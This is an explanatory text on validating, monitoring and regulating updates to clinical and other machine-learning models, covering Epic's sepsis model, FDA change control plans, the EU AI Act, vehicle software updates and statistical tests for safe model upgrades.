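Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

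Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

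Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from different definitions of a correct prediction. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after doctors had acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its scores could partly reflect that a doctor already suspected an infection.

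Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would also miss more cases. Elsewhere, AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in studies summarised by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

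In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one chosen at one hospital could fail badly at another.

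The new version may look somewhat better than it is. The study counted sepsis only in patients who received antibiotics and had cultures taken, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The study also left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the model could not yet give them a reliable score. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

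### Automatic responses

Software can respond to a problem before anybody has diagnosed it. The mildest response is to refuse individual inputs, as the X-ray software does when it marks an image outside its operating domain "not analysed". *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that warns in real time when confidence in a radiology model's output is low. Refusal works while it is rare. If the eighth hospital buys a new machine and the software refuses all 250 of its images a day, the hospital has in effect lost the model, so a high refusal rate needs to trigger an alert.

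A second response is to hand over to a simpler system that engineers can check by conventional means. At the hospitals, this could be a short program that moves images to the top of the list if the referring doctor marked them urgent. It would find fewer collapsed lungs, but its behaviour would be predictable.

In a vehicle, the handover must also come early enough. Suppose a learned system drives a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a simple controller can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 75 metres to stop, and a monitor that takes half a second to react adds another 15. If the monitor detects the problem only 60 metres from an obstacle, the car will hit it even if the controller works perfectly.

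The third response is rollback, which helps only if the new version caused the problem.

| Why misses have risen at the eighth hospital | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| An update made the model worse | Roll back to the previous version |
| The hospital bought a new X-ray machine | Refuse its images until the validator has tested them |
| The code that prepares the images has a fault | Repair the code, because the old model would receive the same bad images |
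| Radiologists now count smaller pockets of air | Retrain, because older versions also learned the old definition |

Leest and colleagues point out that a statistical alert alone is not enough to tell such causes apart. An engineer also needs to know about recent changes to the equipment, software and working practices. Automatic rollback therefore makes most sense soon after an update, when the update is the most likely cause, and for obvious faults such as crashes.

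### When switching off is dangerous

A model that exceeds its limit may still be better than no model. If the X-ray model's miss rate doubles to 20%, it still flags 32 of the day's 40 collapsed lungs, and switching it off would lose all of those flags. Radiologists would still read every image, but some patients would wait longer, and staff who have worked with flags for years may be slower without them. Switching the model off is more dangerous if a hospital has cut its night staff because the model sorts the urgent cases.

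Switching a model off is safer when its outputs do more harm than having none would, for example when flags appear beside the wrong names. A car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight cannot go without control, so its learned system must stay on until something else takes over.

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have a clear owner and "stop rules". For the X-ray model, one rule could be that the software stops showing flags and phones the radiologist on duty as soon as it finds a flag beside the wrong name. If the miss rate exceeds the limit, the model could stay on while the hospital brings in extra readers and the safety board decides, within a day, whether to withdraw it.

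## Deciding in advance which updates are allowed

Retraining can repair a model that has drifted, but it also produces a model that nobody has approved. Hospitals would often be left with an outdated version if every retraining needed new approval, but without any new approvals the regulator's file would soon describe a model that hospitals no longer used.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer that later changes a device generally has to apply again. In 2019 the FDA proposed that manufacturers of AI devices include a description of future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, in their first application. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022.

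A plan is optional, as FDA officials stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). Manufacturers without one can apply each time they want to make a significant change. Minor changes do not belong in a plan because they do not need a new application.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA published its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and issued the current version (2025) in August 2025. Both versions divide a plan into a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

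The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from new makes of imaging machine, and improving results for a group of patients within the original population. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

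In the description, the manufacturer also states how often updates will come and whether people or software will make them. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. Manufacturers must also say whether every copy of the device gets the same update. If each hospital's copy adapts to local patients, seemingly identical copies can give different answers, a problem that Ferrario and Hatherley also note. A radiologist who works at two hospitals would then have to learn how each copy behaves.

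The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results. If a model fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the model. The manufacturer can repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

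The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, because small declines can add up. Suppose the original model misses 5% of cases and each update may miss one percentage point more than the version before it. After five updates, the model could miss 10% even though every update passed. If the same margin were measured from the original, the second update would fail because the model would miss 7%.

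The protocol also covers what happens around the release. The FDA asks manufacturers, for example, how users will learn about the update, whether they can decline it, how the software will display its version, and when the manufacturer would return to an earlier one.

The **impact assessment** compares the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol deals with the risks. It also covers how one change affects another and the combined effect of all the changes.

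The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which means the manufacturer may not sell it and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

### A worked scenario

The current guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. In the 2024 text, the flowchart begins with two questions:

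1. Does the plan list this change?
2. Did the manufacturer make it using the methods in the protocol, and did the result meet the performance targets?

If both answers are yes, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply.

One of the 2024 scenarios resembles the invented hospital example. A hypothetical device checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's list. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to extend the device to more makes of X-ray machine.

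The manufacturer retrains the model on new images, and the retrained model reaches the target in the plan. Tests on the new machines give results statistically equivalent to those on the old ones. The plan covers both changes and the manufacturer followed the protocol, so it can release them without a new application.

The manufacturer then uses the same image collection to train the model to recognise collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the plan does not mention it. The manufacturer has to apply again because the FDA has never considered the risks of using the device to detect collapsed lungs.

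A change can also fail on the second question. In another scenario, the plan allows the manufacturer of ventilator software to retrain its model for a particular group of patients. When it does, it has to determine the right answers by a method other than the protocol's. That change needs a new application even though the plan lists it.

### A short plan for the X-ray model

A plan for the invented X-ray model might look like this.

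| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A: retrain on new X-rays from the eight hospitals to reduce misses or false alarms. B: add a make of X-ray machine. At most four releases a year, with the same version at every hospital |
| Protocol: data | 200 new cases of collapsed lung from each hospital, and 200 from any new make of machine, all unseen by the developer. Radiologists label them without seeing the model's flags |
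| Protocol: retraining | Keep the network design and the code that prepares the images. Change only the training data and the weights |
| Protocol: evaluation | At most 12 misses in each set of 200, false alarms on at most 5% of the other images, and results no worse than those of the incumbent or the original by more than a stated margin |
| Protocol: release | Two weeks of shadow running, then a decision by the safety board. Tell radiologists what share of flags to expect to be right, and keep the old version ready |
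| Impact assessment | A may help one hospital and harm another. B may change results on older machines. Every release must therefore pass every test at all eight hospitals |

Each hospital needs 40 days to collect 200 cases, so the developer can use the plan every three months but not every month. A model with a true miss rate of 5% at every hospital would usually fail the miss test at one or more of them, while a model with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 94% chance of passing at all eight.

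With this plan in force, the developer could sort proposed changes as follows.

| Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|
| A retrained model passes every test | Release it under the plan |
| A retrained model misses 14 of 200 cases at the third hospital | Record the failure and keep the incumbent |
| A language model labels the test cases instead of radiologists | Probably a new application, because the method differs from the protocol |
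| The model also flags severe pneumonia | New application |
| The model also reads children's X-rays | New application |
| The software retrains and releases itself every week | New application |

A mistake in the plan affects every update that follows. If the test cases include patients who already have chest tubes, a model that mostly recognises tubes could pass the tests four times a year, and nothing would prompt the regulator to review it again. The test cases in the first application therefore need more scrutiny than they would for a model that never changes.

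### Few devices have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues used FDA databases to find that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers found a list of modifications for 90% of plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. A missing item may still be in the manufacturer's plan, since public summaries can omit confidential details. But a hospital that relies on these summaries may be unable to find out which changes to expect. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% would tell users through the label or instructions, and only 30% would contact them directly.

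Dabek and colleagues call the low number of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to barriers that remain "unidentified". They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, which is some evidence that less experienced companies can manage it too.

Other explanations are guesses. An earlier trade-press article, Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, suggested that companies might be waiting to see whether plans save time. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models. Timing could also matter, because many of the 794 devices reached the market before the FDA finished its guidance. Comparing the share of devices with plans from year to year would help test whether timing matters, but testing the other explanations would require asking the manufacturers.

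The count also does not measure how often manufacturers use the plans they have. The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, did use its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

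### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance, but it starts by defining which changes require a new conformity assessment, calling them "substantial modifications". As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can make a change later without another assessment if it defined the change during the first one and included it in the technical documentation.

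For the invented X-ray model, planned retraining within the stated limits would not be a substantial change. Adding pneumonia detection without having planned it would be one, because it changes the model's purpose. Unplanned retraining is harder to classify. If it raised the miss rate from 5% to 8%, the developer and the assessor could reasonably disagree about whether the change affects compliance, because the Act sets no figure for accuracy.

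*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two further uncertainties. The Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about future changes, whereas the FDA has published long lists of questions and examples. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in EU medical-device law, where notified bodies oversee changes. Once the Act's duties for medical devices begin in 2028, the X-ray developer will have to satisfy both laws, and a change that one allows in advance might still need approval under the other.

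Regulators elsewhere are considering similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Software updates in vehicles

Vehicle regulators in Europe, Japan and several other places rely more on checking how a car maker handles updates. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a car maker to have a software update management system, which an approval authority must certify and periodically reassess. For each update, the car maker works out whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the authority may have to extend its approval before the car maker can install the update. Otherwise, the car maker records its reasoning and installs the update.

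The regulation also requires that, if an update fails halfway, the car can restore the previous software or enter a safe state. The car maker classifies each update as it comes up and, unlike a manufacturer with an FDA plan, does not have to agree a list of future changes in advance. More therefore depends on the car maker's own judgement.

US car makers certify their own vehicles and do not need the federal safety regulator's approval before an update. The regulator can act when a vehicle has a safety defect, and the manufacturer must then carry out a recall, even if the repair is a software download.

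In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo had already installed new software by the time it filed the recall. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that some incidents happened after an earlier software change meant to fix the problem. Updating a fleet remotely is much faster than repairing it in garages, but the update may not fix the problem. Under a plan like the FDA's, Waymo would have had to state beforehand what test the new software must pass.

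### When a vendor changes the model

All these arrangements rely on the manufacturer controlling its model. Many newer products instead send requests over the internet to a general-purpose model that a vendor trains and runs. The manufacturer never holds the weights, so it cannot compute their hash or keep a copy.

As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess and monitor such devices. Hospitals can still come to depend on a vendor's model for the work around a device.

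Suppose the hospitals in the invented example use a vendor's language model to find collapsed lungs in radiologists' reports, and compare the results with the X-ray model's flags. Radiologists report 40 cases in a day, and the X-ray model misses four of them, or 10%. The vendor then replaces the language model with a version that ignores reports describing the collapse as "tiny". Two of the 40 collapses were described that way, and the X-ray model missed both. The monitoring now shows two misses in 38 cases, or 5.3%, so the X-ray model seems to have improved even though nobody has changed it.

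Vendors often give a model both a general name, which always points to the newest version, and a dated name, which points to one version. A product that uses the dated name avoids the sudden replacement in this example, and its maker can test the next version and decide when to switch.

The maker does not control how long the old version remains available. When the vendor retires it, requests to it stop working, and the maker has to move to another model or withdraw the product. If the product is a medical device, the replacement may need the regulator's approval, which has to come before the vendor's deadline. A change control plan might cover a specific successor that the maker can test by a stated protocol. It would not cover whatever the vendor releases next, because a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement", as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor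 technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

### What fixing a version does not solve

A model version's answers can change even while that version remains available. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two online services. The models read public FDA documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether each met a stated requirement. Suzuki sent each service the same 70 requests, five times a day on two days.

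All 14 combinations of model and service gave different answers to at least one request when it was repeated unchanged. In 12, the verdict changed, for instance from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". The cited evidence changed more often than the verdicts. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5, used through its maker's service, changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and cited different passages on 23.

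Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict all five times within each day. Between the first day and the second, its verdict changed on one request through one service and on two through the other, although the model's name stayed the same. A maker that tested it on a single day would have concluded that its verdicts were stable.

How much a model's answers vary can also depend on the service. Claude Haiku 4.5's full answer varied on 31 requests through one service and on two through the other, with the same version and settings. A record that gives only the model's name and version therefore does not fully identify what the maker tested.

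One cause is that servers process many requests together. The grouping affects the order in which a server adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. This small difference can lead the model to choose another word, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

Running the model on one's own computers can remove this variation. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B, whose weights anyone can download, with software that makes the arithmetic independent of how requests are grouped. All 700 answers over two days were identical, character for character. With that feature off and eight senders at once, the full answer varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict on five. The feature made the run 18% longer. Answers also changed with a different model of graphics processor, so the approved configuration has to include the hardware and server settings as well as the weights.

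Keeping a copy also removes the vendor's deadline, but the maker then has to find and fix the model's faults itself. Suzuki measured only whether the model repeated its answers, not whether they were right, and a fixed model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. A fixed version also doesn't protect against drift. If radiologists adopt a new term for a small collapsed lung, the hospitals' language model may start to miss reports that use it.

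## Testing an update against the model it replaces

Developers eventually have to replace even a fixed model, and someone must then decide whether the new model is better than the current one. Comparing their average scores is not enough, because the new model can make fewer mistakes in total and still miss patients whom the current one would have caught.

### New errors behind a better average

In the invented hospital example, suppose the validator runs both models on the same 800 cases of collapsed lung. The incumbent misses 72 and the candidate misses 64, so the miss rate falls from 9% to 8%, but the case-by-case results are less reassuring.

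| | Candidate finds the case | Candidate misses the case |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent finds the case | 696 | 32 |
| Incumbent misses the case | 40 | 32 |

The candidate finds 40 cases that the incumbent missed but misses 32 that the incumbent found. Researchers call these new errors "negative flips". If the 32 have something in common, such as a small collapse in an elderly patient, the candidate has lost an ability that radiologists may have come to rely on. The totals cannot show this, so the validator has to keep the paired results and look at those 32 images.

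### Failing to find harm does not rule it out

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two release rules that differ, like the safety board's earlier options, in whether doubt counts for or against the model. A "no detected harm" rule releases a candidate unless a test shows that it is worse than the tolerance allows, and a non-inferiority test releases it only if the test shows that it is not. Let $\hat D$ be the measured change in score, $\sigma$ its standard error and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable loss. At 95% confidence, the conditions for release are

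$$\text{no detected harm: } \hat D + 1.645\,\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

$$\text{non-inferiority: } \hat D - 1.645\,\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

A small test has a large standard error $\sigma$, which makes the "no detected harm" rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder. If a candidate's true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and $\sigma$ is 10, the "no detected harm" rule releases the candidate 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

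Checking more slices weakens the "no detected harm" rule further, because testers usually demand stronger evidence of harm in each slice to avoid false alarms. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that exceeded the tolerance by 0.2 percentage points on one slice. It passed the rule in 93% of trials with one slice and in 99.7% with 32. It passed the non-inferiority test in 2.6% of trials with 32 slices. The 20-point example shows that the rule can let large losses through too.

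The safer test needs a lot of data. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on images of handwritten digits, it kept the incumbent in every run, even after further training had improved average accuracy, because the tests were too small to rule out harm. The X-ray hospitals would face the same problem. Suppose the two models differ on 9% of collapsed lungs, as in the table, but are equally good overall. The validator would need about 1,400 such cases, or nine months' worth from a single hospital, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-percentage-point rise in the miss rate.

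### Bio-creep

Updates that each pass a non-inferiority test can still add up to a slow decline, which statisticians who study drug trials call "bio-creep". This is why the FDA wants each version compared with the original as well as the previous one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how bio-creep could affect medical AI.

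They call an update acceptable if it improves at least one measure and loses no more than a set margin on any other. Requiring an improvement is not enough to prevent decline over repeated updates. In one simulation with a margin of five percentage points, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. A hypothetical X-ray model that followed this pattern would change as follows.

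| | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 3% |
| After 1 update | 7.5% | 1.75% |
| After 2 updates | 6.25% | 4.25% |
| After 4 updates | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| After 8 updates | 10% | 8% |

Every update meets the definition of acceptable, yet after eight updates both error rates are five points higher. The safety board's fixed 5% limit on false alarms would stop this model at the fourth update. But a good model can still get worse until it reaches a fixed limit.

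The result depends on which earlier version the candidate has to match. When Feng and colleagues simulated steadily worsening proposals, comparing each one only with the current model consistently led to bio-creep. Comparing only with the original allows an update to pass even if it erases all the improvement made since then. In a simulation where proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, this policy did about as badly as approving everything.

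Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing a candidate with every version approved so far. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals with an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again after a set number of rounds. This method controlled bio-creep in the simulation with worsening proposals. In the simulation with alternating proposals, however, comparing only with the current model gave the best average performance, because its less strict tests let good updates through sooner.

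*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a follow-up from 2020, points out that the guarantee holds only if the data follow one distribution throughout. If the patient mix keeps changing, it is hard even to define a bad approval, because the version that looks worse this month may be better next month.

### BRIDGE: choosing and judging on different data

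As with a reused test set, the best score among many attempts partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and chance moves each measured gain by about one percentage point. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will appear about 1.9 points better than the incumbent.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often such gains disappear. The paper calls an accepted update a false improvement if it does no better than the incumbent on data held out from the start. When any gain on the validation data was enough for acceptance, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements, depending on the collection of datasets. Between 38% and 64% of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than two points.

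BRIDGE is a gate that works with labels the developer already has. In its standard form, the procedure has four steps.

1. Train the basic models on 630 labelled examples, and divide another 1,800 into three groups of 600.
2. Choose the best of 173 candidate settings on two of the groups, and compare it with the incumbent on the remaining group. Do this three times, so that each group judges once.
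3. Pool the three comparisons. Redraw the pooled results at random 20,000 times, calculate the gain each time, and find the value that 95% of these gains exceed.
4. Accept the update if that value is above half a percentage point. Then choose the best setting again, using all 1,800 examples, and deploy it.

| Collection | False improvements when accepting any gain | False improvements with BRIDGE |
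|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

BRIDGE also rejected many good updates. On the 11 new datasets, it accepted about 25 updates per 100 decisions that truly gained more than half a point, while the simple rule accepted about 60.

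On the same 11 datasets, Sunaryono found that the cautious estimate in step 3 was more effective than separating the data. Used alone, the estimate cut false improvements from 19.1% to 7.0%, while separation cut them to 10.8%. With the cautious estimate and the half-point margin already in place, adding separation lowered the rate from 2.7% to 1.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The older method of simply reserving some of the 1,800 examples as a test set also worked well, with a false-improvement rate of 1.3% when a third were reserved and 3.2% when half were. However, BRIDGE accepted between 1.1 and 1.9 times as many updates as this method.

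The clinical result depends on how correct alerts are weighed against false ones. The main score let one correct alert offset four false ones. Per 1,000 patients, the accepted updates added about 91 correct alerts and 197 false ones, so a clinic would have had to follow up 386 patients instead of 98. A clinic without the staff for that might not consider it an improvement. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction was not statistically significant when Sunaryono compared sources instead of tasks. An earlier run on the same tasks, scored differently, failed one of the study's own criteria.

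All the tested models used tabular data, so the method would need a separate trial on X-rays. The low rates are also averages over many decisions, so they are not the probability that any particular update is a false improvement.

### DISCERN: labelling only the disagreements

Live images arrive without labels, and radiologists' time to label them is expensive. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) proposes saving most of that time by labelling only the images on which the two models disagree. If both models give the same answer to an image, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling it cannot help to show which model is better.

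To turn this into a test, let $D$ be 1 if only the candidate is wrong, −1 if only the incumbent is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average of $D$ is the rise in the error rate, $\Delta$. If the models disagree on a share $\rho$ of the inputs, then

$$\Delta = \rho\,E[D \mid \text{disagree}] + (1-\rho)\,E[D \mid \text{agree}] = \rho\,E[D \mid \text{disagree}]$$

The second term is 0 because $D$ is always 0 when the models agree. Since $D$ is at most 1, the error rate cannot rise by more than $\rho$.

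Balachandran's method, DISCERN, uses this result in two stages. Software first runs both models on live inputs, as in shadow running, and measures how often they disagree. If the disagreement rate is reliably below the tolerance, the candidate passes without any labelling. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. An image that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

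Another AI model can steer the sampling towards suspicious cases. Doing this badly wastes labels but does not invalidate the result. However, the choice of what to label must not depend on the right answer. For example, a hospital would bias the estimate if it labelled an image because a doctor had complained about it.

In the invented hospital example, suppose the models disagree on 2% of images. Radiologists then label at most 40 images a day instead of 2,000. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. If the incumbent is right on 30 of the 40 and the candidate on 10, the candidate makes 20 more errors a day, so its error rate is one percentage point higher.

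### Checking after every label

An ordinary statistical test assumes the validator fixes the number of cases beforehand and checks the result once. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result gives a bad model many chances to pass by luck. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) simulated updates that were exactly at the limit and should have passed at most 5% of the time. When they recalculated an ordinary bound after every five samples, 33% passed.

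DISCERN's test remains valid however often someone looks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the candidate is unacceptable. A gambler starts with a stake of 1, never goes into debt, and bets at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the claim were true. In that case the gambler cannot gain on average, whatever rule decides when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. The average final stake is still at most 1, so this can happen at most one time in 20:

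$$P(\text{the stake ever reaches } 20) \le \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

"Ever" includes every moment the validator might check the stake. If the stake reaches 20, the validator can reject the claim and release the candidate immediately.

Suppose the claim being tested is that two models disagree on at least 2% of images. In the simplest bet, each agreement multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, and 149 agreements in a row bring it to 20. A one-off test with no disagreements would also need 149 images, so continuous checking requires no extra images here. But a single disagreement would reduce the stake to zero. Usama and Qadir therefore spread the stake over several possible rates of disagreement, which raises the minimum to 172 images.

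### How DISCERN performed

Balachandran ran more than 14,000 simulated audits on 785 pairs of models, including small language models, with a main tolerance of one percentage point. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% finished without any labels. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed too often to finish without labels, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for the same test with every input labelled.

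The method also raised an alarm within 5,000 inputs in 651 of 660 audits where the update had lowered accuracy by at least two percentage points. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. One of the harmful changes, a form of compression, typically lowered accuracy by 14 points, though an engineer might assume it was safe.

These results depend on stable data. When the inputs changed in sudden bursts, the method's 95% range missed the true value at some point in 16% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced this to 6.5% of the 2,000-input periods. DISCERN is also designed for answers that can be scored against a label, and its guarantees do not cover the quality of open-ended text.

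An organisation can divide one error budget across a long series of updates, so that all the verdicts are probably correct. This does not prevent bio-creep by itself, because an update can correctly pass the test while performing slightly worse than the model it replaces, and these small losses can add up.

### An overall tolerance can hide missed cases

For the X-ray model, a tolerance of one percentage point is dangerously loose. It allows 20 extra errors a day on 2,000 images, and all 20 could be missed collapsed lungs, which would be half of the day's 40 cases.

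DISCERN could pass a harmful candidate without requiring any labels. Suppose the models disagree on ten images a day, or 0.5%, and all ten show collapsed lungs that only the incumbent finds. The disagreement rate is well below the tolerance, yet the miss rate has risen by 25 percentage points. Errors can also cancel out. If the candidate raises 20 fewer false alarms but misses 20 more cases, its overall error rate does not change.

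The board therefore has to set separate tolerances for missed cases and false alarms. It might allow the miss rate to rise by at most two percentage points. Radiologists can still skip the images on which the models agree, because a newly missed case is always one that the incumbent flagged and the candidate did not. If the models disagree on 2% of images, radiologists would still label at most 40 a day.

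Labeling fewer images does not shorten the wait for enough sick patients, however. By the earlier estimate, both models need to read images of about 1,400 collapsed lungs, which would take all eight hospitals together 35 days to collect. In that time, radiologists would label the roughly 1,400 images, out of 70,000, on which the models disagree. A test that allows continuous checking would take somewhat longer, and a separate result for one hospital would still take at least nine months.

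The comparison also leaves out every case that both models miss, because nobody labels those images. If drift has raised the incumbent's miss rate to 15%, a candidate that also misses 15% of cases will pass. So the validator still has to test the candidate directly against the 10% limit.

### Declared change envelopes

Regulators increasingly allow changes that a developer has described in advance. Someone then has to check that the update did not also change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Usama and Qadir propose that the developer define a region of inputs, called a declared change envelope, and publish its hash before training. The developer then cannot redraw the region to fit the result. Any answer that changes outside the envelope counts as leakage, so the leakage rate is

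$$\lambda = P(\text{the two models' answers differ} \mid \text{the input is outside the envelope})$$

Software can measure leakage, meaning changes to the model's answers outside the envelope, without labels and use the betting test to certify that it is below a limit. DISCERN's label-free stage would not work here, because a useful update is supposed to change many answers inside the envelope. Improvements outside the envelope also count as leakage, because the test checks only where the model changed.

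Usama and Qadir trained narrow updates to language models and compared the models' answers before and after each update on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. Some updates concerned medical or legal questions, and another taught the model to file science and technology news under business. For these updates, only about 7–36% of the answers that changed were inside the envelope.

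One medical update to Qwen, an open-weight model, changed 22% of its answers to medical questions and 10% of its answers to other questions. Nearly 8% of its answers to the other questions switched between right and wrong, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem because accuracy on those questions rose by about one point.

In the news update, "Business" was always option C in the training questions. More than 80% of the answers that changed outside the envelope changed to C, so the model had partly learned to prefer that letter. Shuffling the options during training cut Qwen's leakage from 22% to 8%.

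### Anchoring the candidate to the incumbent

The remedy that worked best was anchoring. During training, the developer also gives the model unlabelled questions in the format it will meet in use, and adds a penalty for departing from the incumbent's answers:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the new task} + \beta \times \text{average divergence from the incumbent}$$

A larger $\beta$ holds the candidate closer to the incumbent. On Qwen, anchoring cut leakage from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news update. The anchored news update still did what its developers intended. Other common remedies, such as training more gently or mixing in old examples, either left the news update with too much leakage to certify or removed much of the intended change.

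With anchoring, the medical, legal and news updates to Qwen and Llama, another open-weight model, were all certified as having at most 5% leakage. Certification took between 200 and 1,750 unlabelled questions. Anchoring reduced a small medical gain on Qwen. Updates to a third model, Mistral, were usually not certified.

Here too, an average can hide a large change in one group of inputs. In one test, an anchored update that taught the model false facts leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the answers to one type of question. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for each group of inputs that matters.

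Suppose the developer retrains the invented X-ray model to improve results at the eighth hospital and declares that hospital's images as the envelope. The other seven hospitals send 1,750 images a day, including 35 that show collapsed lungs. A 5% limit on changes outside the envelope would let the model's answer change on 87 of those images, more than twice the number that show collapsed lungs. The board could set a much stricter limit on images that the old model flagged and the new one doesn't. Software can count these without labels.

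### Why open-ended chat could not earn a certificate

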